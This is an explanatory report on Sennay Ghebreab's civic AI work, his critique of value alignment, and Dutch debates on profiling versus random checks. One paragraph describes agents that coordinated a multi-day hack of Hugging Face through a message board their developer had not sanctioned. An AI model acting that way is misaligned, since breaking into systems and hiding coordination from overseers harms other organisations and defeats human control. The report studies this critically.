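# Sennay Ghebreab on civic AI and equal opportunity

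## Who Sennay Ghebreab is and what civic AI means

Sennay Ghebreab is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of Socially Intelligent AI at the University of Amsterdam (UvA). He founded the Civic AI Lab, which two Amsterdam universities run with the City of Amsterdam and the Dutch interior ministry. Civic AI is artificial intelligence designed, built and used with and for citizens, with the aim of equal opportunity rather than profit or control. Equal opportunity here means that people's chances at school, in health care or on public transport do not depend on their background or neighbourhood. Ghebreab came to the idea of civic AI after about ten years of warning that machines pick up human prejudice.

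### From medical images to bias

According to PublicSpaces' *Sennay Ghebreab*, Ghebreab earned a master's degree in information systems at the University of Amsterdam in 1996. He earned a doctorate there in 2001 on computer vision and medical imaging, which involves getting computers to interpret pictures such as scans. He then held a postdoctoral post at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The University of Amsterdam lists later posts in computer science and psychology, and one as head of social sciences at Amsterdam University College.

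Ghebreab's years outside computer science changed what he worked on. He compared how brains and computer-vision systems recognise images, and found that both take shortcuts. In a September 2019 interview with Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, he gave the example of a cow, which people recognise quickly partly from the grassy colours around it, because cows usually stand in meadows. Machines learn similar associations from the people who collect and label their data, and some of those associations are discriminatory. Ghebreab had experienced this in 2005, when a revolving door with an image-recognition camera turned for white colleagues at the university but not for him. He suspects that its makers had trained it only on photographs of white people.

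In 2009 Ghebreab began teaching a course called Information, Communication and Cognition. His students hardly believed that a machine could discriminate, or that they did so themselves. They changed their minds after working with machine learning and seeing a system draw false conclusions from data that people had mislabelled. In 2015 a Google photo app labelled black people as animals, which brought the subject to public attention. Ghebreab responded with a spoken column on what computers can teach people about discrimination. By 2020, when the University of Amsterdam interviewed him, he was focusing less on warnings and more on how AI could counter inequality. The university gave him the chair in 2023. When it announced the appointment, it noted that he was also a member of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the Dutch interior ministry had set up.

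### The scandal and the lab

The main cautionary example in Ghebreab's work is the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which parents' claims for childcare benefit to check, and one factor in the model was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Speaking to Computable in December 2020, Ghebreab summed up the Dutch data protection authority's finding as ethnic profiling by algorithm. The damage came after the selection, when parents often had to repay thousands of euros, wrongly and without much further investigation, as van Huffelen (2023), then the state secretary for digitalisation, recalled in a speech. According to *Infinity, Kaleidoscopy and Society* (2023), Ghebreab's inaugural lecture for the chair, the system falsely flagged tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from ethnic minorities and low-income families, and the affair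 brought down the government. He does not chiefly blame the software, which in his view applied what officials already assumed about such families. He has also said that more co-creation, meaning development together with the people affected, would have led to fewer problems of this kind. This is a conjecture, because although parents involved in the development might well have objected to the nationality indicator, on van Huffelen's account a proper investigation of each case would also have spared many of them without co-creation.

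Ghebreab had proposed the lab before the affair reached its height. In the 2019 interview he presented it as an answer to companies and organisations that build AI with too little regard for civil rights. A shorter item in Computable reported his advice at the time, which was to take civil rights into account from the start, be very critical of data labels, and form inclusive development teams.

Funding the lab was harder. It was to join the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network in which most labs worked with a company, such as the bank ING, on a problem that the company brought and paid for. ICAI also required at least five doctoral researchers per lab. One funder pulled out at the last moment, and the lab did not start in late 2019 as planned. In July 2020 the University of Amsterdam's *Municipality, VU and UvA open lab for social AI* (2020) announced the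 funding: €400,000 from the city over four years, €900,000 from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) and €1.5 million from the University of Amsterdam (UvA). The interior ministry later agreed to contribute too, but the two universities paid most of the total, which Ghebreab put at about €3 million.

Personal standing helped too. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam that city officials first knew him as a citizen who helped refugees take part in Amsterdam life, and learned only later that he was a scientist. The lab opened online on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day, with a keynote by Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University, as openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, records. It began with one doctoral project in each of five fields:

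- Education: fairer models for dividing money among pupils and schools.
- Welfare: why childhood overweight and obesity are more common in some neighbourhoods, and how surroundings and chances to exercise bear on them.
- Environment: algorithms that use images of streets to show inequality between neighbourhoods in health, schooling, crime and income.
- Mobility: public transport data, combined with people's journeys and social background, to find groups who cannot easily get around the city.
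- Health: linked data on births and youth health care, from which researchers extract factors that predict later problems.

ICAI's *Civic AI Lab* page still lists the same partners (the city, the ministry and the two universities) and the same five fields. The lab has since joined a six-year, €3.1 million project under the University of Twente. LAB42, the UvA's AI community, describes the project as a way to bring underrepresented communities into city policy and technology.

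### Four tests for civic AI

Ghebreab has explained civic AI piecemeal, in interviews over several years and in one long lecture. This report groups his statements under four tests of its own: whose purpose a system serves, who takes part in making it, what it measures, and who is accountable for it.

"We're not developing AI technology to enhance processes for increasing financial gains," Ghebreab told Silicon Canals at the launch. He named equal opportunity and equal treatment as the basis of the lab's work. His reasoning goes back to the 2019 interview. A company's business model puts the customer at the centre, but citizens have a right to equal treatment whether or not they buy anything. Ghebreab doubted that Google, Facebook or Twitter would change their business models to serve all groups more fairly. According to a 2021 profile in Computable, he sees nothing wrong with economic motives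 for AI until an application discriminates, and his research group at the UvA also works on automated decisions in finance. He sets justice and solidarity against three motives: profit, control and power. The last two apply to governments as much as to companies.

Ghebreab's motto from 2019 is that "ai for all cannot be without ai by all". In the lecture, he asks for citizens and civil society to help design, develop, deploy and improve AI, which goes beyond consulting them. He admits that the hard part is finding people whom a community trusts and keeping them on as full partners after the first meeting. In Innovation Origins' *Combating inequality of opportunity through proper utilization of AI* (2020), he said that minority groups must also take some responsibility for getting involved, because only those who participate can make sure that algorithms serve their interests. That is a lot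 to ask of people with little time or reason to trust the city. The lab's own start did not meet his standard for participation. The researchers chose the first five projects with the city, which also supplied data, and none of the launch accounts mentions residents taking part in the choice.

The choice of what a system measures can determine its results before anyone tunes it. Ghebreab's favourite example is an American algorithm that health institutions and insurers applied to some 200 million people. It was meant to find high-risk patients so that they could get more care, but it estimated risk from what each patient's care had cost in the past. Segregation and discrimination had kept spending on black patients low. Although its calculations were correct, the algorithm therefore rated black people as lower risk than equally sick white people, which gave them less access to care. Ghebreab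 wants developers to build in "equity metrics" that take account of gender, age and ethnicity. He also wants the lab's AI to both expose and reduce unequal chances in the city.

One such metric, which he named in 2019, is differential fairness. It rests on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality, that people can face discrimination as, say, black women that neither black men nor white women face. For a system that flags people for checks, the metric compares the share flagged in every combination of the protected characteristics. The system satisfies differential fairness at level ε if, for every possible outcome, the rate in one combination is never more than e^ε times the rate in another. At ε = 0 all the rates are equal. In an invented example with four groups of the same size, a system flags 6% of migrant women, 2% of migrant men, 2% of other women and 6% of other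 men. The rate is then 4% for both women and men, and for both migrants and everyone else, so checking sex or migration background alone would show no difference. But the system flags migrant women three times as often as migrant men, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Ghebreab has said least about who is accountable for an AI system. He wants people to be able to trace how an algorithm reached its result, and does not believe companies that claim they can already explain everything their algorithms do. In 2020 he complained that developers were still building algorithms with no oversight of how they were made or used. He thinks oversight is a job for government, but said in 2019 that government lacked the technical skill and diversity of staff to do it well, and might be running discriminatory algorithms itself. The lab was also meant to answer residents' questions about AI,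 but that does not give them a place to appeal. Two of the lab's funders, the city and the ministry, are also among the bodies that such a lab would need to criticise.

### Inverse surveillance

Officials or companies ordinarily use AI to watch citizens. The 2021 Computable profile, for example, mentions authorities using it to monitor poor residents of deprived neighbourhoods. Part of an answer is the "inverse surveillance AI" that Ghebreab described in the 2023 lecture, which people use to watch government authorities and companies and hold them accountable. He spent only a few sentences on it and gave no worked example.

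In the Asimov Institute's *Empowering Citizens with Inverse Surveillance AI*, van der Laarse and Neuman (2021) describe a project built on the same reversal. They noted that "inverse surveillance" was already in use, often as a synonym for sousveillance, or watching from below, but that neither sousveillance nor counter-surveillance quite matched what they meant. A later paper from the project, *Case Study*, shows how the idea might work. In it, Singh and van der Laarse (2021) set out to predict the CO2 emissions of flights at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. Schiphol had promised to be CO2-neutral by 2030, but the promise left out flights, whose growth would largely cancel the gain. Predicting the missing emissions lets outsiders compare the promise with total emissions, flights included.

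Inverse surveillance uses the same ordinary prediction methods that a fraud department might use, but applies them to an organisation's behaviour instead of a person's. It therefore does well on accountability. It is not automatically civic in the other respects, because a few specialists can build such a tool without asking any resident what is worth monitoring.

### Neither "AI for social good" nor bias removal

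Civic AI overlaps with "AI for social good", the common label for AI projects with charitable or public aims, more than the lab's rhetoric suggests. The University of Amsterdam's *Civic AI Lab shared valuable lessons* (2024) places the lab in that field, and in the lecture Ghebreab called it one of the first public-public ICAI labs for social good. The two differ in who decides. In *Presentation by Paul Verhagen, strategic liaison, UvA*, Verhagen (2025) described doing "AI for the good" as still very top-down, with officials in The Hague or Amsterdam doing what they think is right. The Civic AI Lab treats this as only a first step towards AI that people help to make and eventually own, so a well-meant project can still fall short if the public doesn't take part.

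Removing bias from an existing system is an even narrower job, which means accepting the system's task and checking whether the system treats groups alike in carrying it out. Ghebreab considers this work necessary, and much of his teaching was about it, but civic AI also involves asking whether the task was worth automating and who got to decide that.

A city's fraud model shows how much the two can differ. In the 2019 interview, Computable cited Rotterdam's use of SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud with benefits and allowances. Its algorithms marked 1,200 addresses as high-risk, and the trade union FNV said that in some neighbourhoods with many migrants, residents at one address in ten could expect a home visit from investigators. A city could repair such a model so that it flags every combination of sex, age and background at the same rate, making ε zero, without involving any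 residents in the repair.

The corrected model would be an improvement, since fewer people would face a home visit because of where their parents were born. It would still fail on participation, because officials and engineers alone decided what counts as suspicious. It would also fail on measurement, because it estimates how likely residents are to cheat and doesn't record whether they receive what they are entitled to. If the city runs it only in poor districts, equal rates within those districts don't change the fact that investigators never look elsewhere. The model could pass or fail on accountability, depending on how the city uses it. A city that explains each flag and hears appeals before it demands money would avoid much of what went wrong in the benefits scandal.

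People will disagree about purpose. A city can argue that catching fraud also helps poor families, because fraud drains money meant for them, and that someone has to choose which claims to check. Ghebreab's contrast between control and justice is hard to reconcile with that argument. Read strictly, it would mean that no fraud model could be civic, even one that benefit recipients had helped design. A looser reading would let recipients decide whether they want such checks and on what terms, which is closer to the motto of AI by all.

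## Why Ghebreab thinks aligning AI with existing values is not enough

Much AI safety research deals with value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives and actions match human values and intentions. In his inaugural lecture of 15 December 2023, Ghebreab objected that many existing human values are not worth matching. He wants people to learn and align values with one another first. He reached this position through a long comparison between AI and mirrors.

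### Mirror, infinity mirror, kaleidoscope

Ghebreab used Melchior-Bonnet's book *The Mirror: A History* to describe the functions mirrors have served over the centuries. He said there were five but named four. Reflection shows how a person or thing looks. Introspection means examining one's own thoughts, motives and actions. Imagination means picturing what a person or society might become. Around 1650, for instance, the Jesuit Kircher developed a mirror machine that could show viewers with an animal's head in place of their own. Transformation means actually changing, as when less privileged people in the Renaissance used mirrors to make themselves look like the wealthy.

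AI could do all this for a whole society, because it draws on data that people generate collectively. Ghebreab took an example from the comedian Bassem Youssef, who had asked ChatGPT whether Israelis deserve to be free and whether Palestinians do. ChatGPT answered "Yes" about Israelis and "It is complex" about Palestinians. This single exchange is weak evidence about world opinion, but it illustrates Ghebreab's hope that people who see something ugly in AI's output will ask what in their society produced it.

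He fears that they will get an infinity mirror instead, with two parallel mirrors that repeat one image, smaller each time. One mirror stands for the public sector, particularly academia, and the other for the private sector, particularly big technology companies. Between them, AI keeps returning the same opinions and behaviour. A kaleidoscope has a third mirror, which stands for citizens, communities and civil society, and it produces new patterns. But a kaleidoscope rearranges the same few pieces of glass, so the comparison doesn't explain why citizens would bring better values to AI and not just more of them.

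### What Ghebreab takes from Paulo Freire

Ghebreab bases his explanation on a cycle of oppression that he takes from *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970), by the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. In this cycle, parents and schools teach children assumptions about people's roles, and churches, laws and media reinforce those assumptions until most people conform, often without noticing. Ghebreab sees developers as part of the same cycle and interprets the childcare benefits scandal that way.

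Freire argued that oppressed people have to take part in their own liberation. *AI Literacy* (2026) summarises his attack on "banking" education, in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. This passivity is harmful because it keeps people from understanding and challenging the conditions they live in. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) apply this argument to technology in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, comparing technologists to teachers and users to students. They quote Freire's warning against treating the oppressed as "objects which must be saved from a burning building". The same idea supports Ghebreab's call for AI made by citizens, because if experts hand down a fair system, everyone else remains as dependent on them as before.

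Taking part is also supposed to change people's values. In stages that Ghebreab credited to Bobby Harro, people drop harmful beliefs, connect with people outside their group and build new shared cultures. An "ethics of life", based on dignity and solidarity, then replaces the "ethics of the market". Ghebreab gave little evidence that this happens. He pointed to the rising number of citations of Freire's book as a sign that people are ready, but citations mostly measure academics' interest.

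### The argument against AI safety

Ghebreab compressed his case against current AI safety into a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. AI takes its values from the society that builds it.
2. Those values conflict with one another and include discrimination, polarisation and hate.
3. Aligning AI with human values therefore passes these faults on.
4. So AI will do harm despite alignment, and even because of it.

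Few people would dispute that human values conflict or that some are discriminatory. The unusual claim is that AI can do harm because it is aligned with such values. If an office has a discriminatory policy, a system that follows its instructions well does harm by working as intended, not by accidentally failing to follow them.

### What AI systems learn from people

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) supports Ghebreab's view, saying that models reproduce the raters' biases and that averaging the ratings erases conflicting preferences. But "society" is too broad a name for the source of those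 biases and preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

Some of the answers raters give may not reflect values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on such data learns partly from noise, which doesn't help the defenders of alignment much, because the inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out.

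Engineers can do something about conflicting values. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) showed that averaging people's preferences lets the majority's dominate. In a controlled experiment, keeping different groups' preferences separate during training raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This suggests that at least part of the majority's dominance came from a design choice. But the remaining gap was still large, and real populations don't divide neatly into groups.

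### Alignment without copying

The step from flawed values to flawed AI is the weakest in Ghebreab's argument, because alignment need not copy how people behave now. Three years before the lecture, Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, addressed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguished six things an AI system could align with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, those they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. He rejected revealed preferences as a sufficient guide for much the same reason as Ghebreab. People who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, so a system that gives them what they seem to want can act on entrenched discrimination.

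Gabriel concluded that people need a fair way to choose principles for AI, and considered three. They could start from human rights, which many cultures support for different reasons. They could ask what everyone would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could vote and deliberate. People behind the veil might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off, which is close to what Ghebreab wants. AI aligned with that principle would have to resist even common prejudices.

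Ghebreab himself made a similar recommendation in *Artificial Intelligence Threat or Opportunity?*, the slides for an earlier talk. He urged designers to replace objectives such as cost and time with human values such as equality and privacy. Designers who do this are choosing which values to align a system with.

His objection does apply to one form of pluralistic alignment, the research that tries to make models serve people with different values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists three forms. A model can present the range of reasonable answers to a question, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give answers that match the spread of opinion in a population. Only the last copies society by design. If 30% of a population distrusts a minority, a well-matched model would express that distrust in roughly 30% of its answers about that minority. Presenting the range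 of reasonable answers avoids this, provided that someone decides which answers are reasonable.

There is also some evidence that public input can reduce bias. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used public input to write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses in training to judge its own answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how participants suggested principles and voted on them. The resulting model showed less bias than one trained on the standard constitution (across nine social dimensions, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*) and did equally well on benchmarks such as mathematics. This counts against Ghebreab's claim that alignment passes prejudice on, but supports his view that citizens should take part.

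Newer proposals would make such input easier to repeat. *Living constitutions* (2026) outlines how to revise a constitution continually, using ideas from participatory design and citizen science. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), researchers built AI agents to represent different human perspectives in policy discussions. In a simplified version, 746 participants preferred this method to a process with a single AI. This doesn't show that the agents represented anyone accurately, and the researchers advise against replacing people with them.

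### Can alignment itself cause harm?

The most direct evidence that bias can arise because of alignment comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B model before and after alignment training. When they asked directly whether the model agreed with racist associations, such as a link between "black" and "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. When they asked it to pair words itself, the share of biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. They argue that the aligned model tended to read "black" and "white" as colours, so its safeguards against racism did not switch on. In a smaller Llama model, strengthening the internal signals for race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

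This side effect of alignment is real, but it may be narrower than it appears from the figures. When the researchers used names that indicate race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure was only 38.5%. Some of the bias in the main test may therefore reflect the connotations of dark and light colours more than judgements about people.

Other tests give mixed results. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts. The models refused to link a marginalised group with a bad trait more often than they refused to link a privileged group with a good one. For caste, the refusal rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotype. The researchers, who all work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that alignment hides bias from obvious tests but leaves it in place elsewhere.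 Their results don't all fit this conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype in every decision question it answered but in only 57% of the less obvious sentence completions.

Extra reasoning can also reduce this kind of bias. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used word-pairing tests scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.589 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.181 with it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, scored 0.413. Scores for Gemini and Llama models hardly changed. Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the results suggest that hidden bias is not an inevitable result of alignment.

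In all these experiments the developers wanted an unbiased model and didn't fully get one. Many alignment researchers would call that a failure of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classes biased systems in welfare, policing and mortgage lending as value misalignment, which makes a well-aligned system that discriminates almost a contradiction. Ghebreab's claim makes more sense if we ask whose values the system matches. The Dutch tax office's risk model matched officials' assumptions but violated parents' right to equal treatment. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "aligned" and partly about power, because the institution that orders a system usually decides what counts as success.

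### Would agreement among people be enough?

Ghebreab proposes making human-human alignment the main goal, with human-machine alignment as a "natural byproduct". In the official summary of the lecture, he describes the current relationship between society and AI as a catch-22, and sees coordination among people, with the help of AI, as the only way out. AI would reveal discrimination and help people understand and shape fairer policies.

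Ghebreab did not say what should happen when people continue to disagree. Gabriel expects that they will, and notes that in social choice theory every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. He therefore looks for agreement on a limited set of principles, which people may accept for different reasons. Human-human alignment would be more plausible if it meant agreement on such principles rather than a shared set of values.

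Even if people fully agreed on which values AI should follow, getting AI systems to follow them would remain a problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents organised it on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. No public debate was needed to establish that the agents should not break into another company's systems, but OpenAI lacked the means to make them comply. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

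The training method also affects which values are easy to build into an AI system. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, suits moral theories that maximise something, such as happiness. Rights that nobody may trade away are harder to build in. Even a community that agreed unanimously on such rights might not know how to make an AI system respect them.

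### A reply on Ghebreab's behalf

Ghebreab could drop the word "byproduct" and keep his priorities. It would fit his position to reply, though he has not done so himself, that technical research can make a system follow instructions, but politics determines who gives them. If a benefits office distrusts poor families, a system that follows its instructions more reliably will harm those families more consistently.

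The reply also applies to principles and public constitutions, because someone decides which questions the public gets to answer. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) describes a model that generates varied images of public spaces, although its training has collapsed the community's disagreements into a single objective, so the variety hides one fixed set of categories. Mitra and colleagues make a related point about participatory design, where technologists usually set the terms of participation and can block proposals they dislike. Companies have kept that power over their models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds clear evidence that major AI developers have explored democratic control of alignment, but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted it.

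This is a good answer to anyone who thinks better principles are enough. It is also more modest than the lecture's claim that AI safety is likely to contribute to oppression, since it implies only that AI safety is incomplete. By the same standard, Ghebreab's own kaleidoscope would fail if researchers invited citizens in but kept the final say.

### The AI pause and the EU AI Act

Ghebreab said that after a scandal, people often blame AI instead of examining the institutions behind it. He thinks this sets humans against machines and leads business leaders, politicians, scientists and artists to call for an AI pause when they should call for social reflection. The best-known call, an open letter of March 2023, asked for a six-month moratorium on more powerful AI, according to Kahn (2023) in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

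His diagnosis fits the letter poorly. Popular Science reported that the signatories complained of AI labs in an "out-of-control race", a criticism of companies that is close to his own criticism of the ethics of the market. A pause could also give people time to reflect. Ghebreab would have a better case against the plan for those six months, because it relied on independent outside experts. The demand for a pause has since entered electoral politics. In Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026), a Democratic candidate for the US Senate argues that AI is advancing faster than governments and researchers can set up safeguards.

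Ghebreab also objected to the EU AI Act, on which negotiators had reached a provisional deal only days before the lecture. He said it would prohibit face recognition and abusive mass surveillance, but most likely with an exception for migration and border control. Rights groups gave a similar warning that month, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act leaves asylum seekers unprotected*.

He was largely right about the result for migrants, although the Act produces it in a different way. The Act has no general ban on face recognition, but since 2 February 2025 it has banned the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, with exceptions. Live facial recognition for identity checks at border crossings is "high-risk", according to *Migration, asylum and border control management* from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, and the Act allows high-risk systems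 if they meet certain requirements. The same category covers lie detectors in visa interviews and systems that use nationality to help predict which visa applicants will overstay. The Act prohibits such a prediction system only if it amounts to "social scoring", a general rating of people's behaviour across different areas of life.

A high-risk label does not by itself make a system lawful. The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the category only where other EU and national law permits the use, so a border agency must still follow the rules on discrimination and privacy. But Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) warns that the exceptions for migration will make it harder to hold authorities accountable. Verfassungsblog adds that the ban on remote identification takes effect only by 2031 for law enforcement's use of the EU's large-scale databases, and that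 people must rely on existing human rights law until then.

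## Measuring inequality instead of predicting who is a risk

Ghebreab criticized the AI Act for leaving room for surveillance at the border. He also wants the Dutch government to stop using data about its residents to guess who might be cheating. He doesn't want it to stop collecting the data, because the same records can be used to reveal unequal treatment.

### Three uses of the same records

Researchers could use a city's data on residents' incomes, addresses, households and benefits to work out, for each district, what share of the families entitled to an allowance receive it. This maps group inequality, and no family gets a letter or a visit because of it. If the researchers also compare ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability, they are using equality data, which is data broken down by protected characteristics to reveal unequal treatment or outcomes.

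A welfare office could use the same records to predict which families are missing out on benefits, and phone them. This is supportive profiling, which aims to find people who need help or protection. A fraud team could instead use the records to predict which families claim too much, and visit them. Most of the Dutch debate about data-driven profiling concerns this last use.

The three uses differ in who suffers from a mistake. A bad map sends money to the wrong district. A supportive profile can miss someone who needs help, as the American health algorithm did with black patients. A bad fraud profile gets an honest family investigated.

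### The State Commission's case against profiling

Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University chaired the profiling subcommittee of the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (State Commission against Discrimination and Racism). Its findings appeared on 7 May 2026 in *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"). The government had asked whether to ban the use of ethnicity in fraud detection, and whether agencies' use of race and nationality in risk profiles could be limited to protecting or supporting people. The commissioners found that the law already left very little room for using ethnicity against fraud. They considered the broader question of whether data-driven profiling is suitable at all for a government that wants to prevent discrimination, and judged profiling by three standards of good administration.

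The first standard is the rule of law, which requires a clear legal basis, equal treatment and a real chance to object. No single Dutch law covers profiling, so agencies largely regulate themselves. The State Commission gives the example of OxRec, an algorithm that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The justice inspectorate found software errors, badly outdated data and variables that could stand in for a migration background. The probation service received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020, but it stopped using OxRec only after the inspectorate's investigation in 2026.

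The second standard, democracy, requires that political decisions be made openly and that the people affected have a say. The commissioners say that officials usually present profiling as a technical matter of efficiency, and that the public often can't find out where it happens. On 26 March 2026 the government's algorithm register listed 1,392 algorithms, and agencies had classed only 38 of them as high-risk AI. That figure alone proves little, because many of the listed algorithms do harmless tasks such as handling e-mail. But many municipalities had registered nothing, and the data protection authority has warned that some agencies misclassify algorithms to avoid transparency rules.

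The third standard, administrative capacity, concerns whether a policy works and is proportionate. The State Commission found that agencies often had no evidence that profiling worked better than the alternatives. DUO, the student finance agency, had not looked hard enough at other methods before using an algorithm to check grants for students living away from home. Agencies also tend to count the offenders they catch, although the purpose of enforcement is to get people to follow the rules.

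Since 2013 the government has treated a culpable failure to supply information as fraud, against the advice of the Council of State, which wanted to keep the word for intentional deceit. A model trained on such cases may learn to identify people who struggle with forms. The tax office also had a rule of thumb that a high benefit meant a high risk. Parents with the lowest incomes were entitled to the highest childcare benefits, so this rule singled out the poor without using data on ethnicity.

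The commissioners therefore want the government to stop current and planned profiling, and instead check people at random or check everyone. If it still wants to profile, they say it should first show that profiling is necessary, proportionate and does not discriminate. They also want a central supervisor to test profiles in advance, because each agency assesses only its own profile and would not notice if five agencies kept choosing the same people.

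A defender of profiling could reply that better laws, a complete register and proper appeals would deal with many of these faults. The commissioners base their answer mainly on the record, and they doubt that many agencies can meet the high requirements already in a draft national standard for profiling algorithms. This is a good reason to stop systems that are running without safeguards, but a weaker reason to reject a future system that passes every test, and the commissioners do leave room for one.

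### An example with two districts

The State Commission also warns of feedback loops. An agency that concentrates its checks on one group finds more violations there, and then treats the violations as a reason to keep checking that group.

In an invented example, districts A and B each have 10,000 households on benefits, and 5% of the claims in each contain an error. Last year an agency checked 300 households in A and 100 in B, and found 15 errors in A and 5 in B. If it divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the errors it found, A gets 300 again. This can go on for years, and the agency's figures will seem to justify it, even though both districts have the same error rate and an even split would also find 20 errors.

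Now suppose that the true error rates are 8% in A and 2% in B. The uneven split then finds more.

| True error rates (A, B) | Checks (A, B) | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 300, 100 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| 5%, 5% | 200, 200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 8%, 2% | 300, 100 | 24 + 2 = 26 |
| 8%, 2% | 200, 200 | 16 + 4 = 20 |

This is the efficiency case for profiling. With the same staff, the agency finds 30% more errors.

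An agency can break the loop in the first case simply by comparing errors per check instead of total errors, since 15 out of 300 and 5 out of 100 are the same rate. This doesn't work if inspectors search harder in A, for example by visiting homes there and only sending letters in B, or if the agency never checks a group at all. Random checks avoid the second problem, so even an agency that believes in profiling needs some to find out whether its profile is right.

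The uneven split finds six more errors, but it gives an honest household in A a 3% chance of being checked, compared with 1% in B. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a check involves. Being asked for a payslip is a nuisance, but being selected did far more damage in the childcare benefits scandal.

### Do random checks work as well?

In an interview with the UvA about the findings, Ghebreab said scientific research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling, but he named no study. The State Commission makes a weaker claim, that evidence for the benefits of profiling is often missing, especially in comparison with random samples. That lack of evidence doesn't show that the two methods are equally effective. If effectiveness means errors found per check, the 8% and 2% example shows that random checks can do worse.

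Two theoretical arguments still support Ghebreab's position. One comes from the debate about ethnic profiling and terrorism, on which the State Commission cites an article by William Press. In a simple example, there is one offender among 2,000 people. Half of the people are in group A and half in group B, and each person in A is four times as likely to be the offender as each person in B. Guards stop people one at a time and don't remember whom they have already cleared. If person *i* is the offender with probability *p*ᵢ, and the guards pick that person at each stop with probability *q*ᵢ, they need on average Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ stops to find the offender.

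If the guards stop people at random, every *q*ᵢ is 1/2,000 and they need 2,000 stops on average. If they profile heavily, stopping people in proportion to their risk so that *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, they still need 2,000 on average, because they keep stopping the same innocent people in A. The best form of profiling is to stop people in proportion to the square root of their risk, which takes 1,800 stops on average, 10% fewer than random stops.

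But a benefits office keeps files, so it can avoid checking anyone twice. If it does, and checks everyone in A before starting on B, it needs about 700 checks on average, compared with about 1,000 in random order. The argument therefore supports Ghebreab's case better for guards at a station than for the agencies he is criticising.

The other argument is about deterrence. The State Commission points out that people outside the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks. Suppose that moving from an even split of checks between the two districts to one with more checks in A lowers the error rate in A from 8% to 7.5% but raises it in B from 2% to 3%. The agency would find about 25 errors instead of 20 and could report a success, even though the number of households with errors rose from 1,000 to 1,050. Profiling could instead reduce errors overall, depending on how strongly each group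 reacts. Deterrence works only on people who cheat deliberately, and many cases labelled benefit fraud are mistakes.

An agency could settle much of this by choosing part of its checks at random and comparing the results and costs with those of its profile. Until agencies do so, the better argument for random checks is that they are fairer, easier to explain and less likely to lead to another scandal, which can require billions in compensation. These benefits may well be worth some missed errors. Carolus Grütters suggested to the commissioners that the law should prescribe random samples unless an agency shows that they are impossible and that its own selection doesn't discriminate. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, and it doesn't depend on random checks always finding as much as a profile does.

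Full checks are harder to arrange. At 400 checks a year, the agency in the example would need 50 years to cover both districts. Full checks suit small schemes, or rules that a computer can check for everyone by comparing records.

### Profiling people to help them

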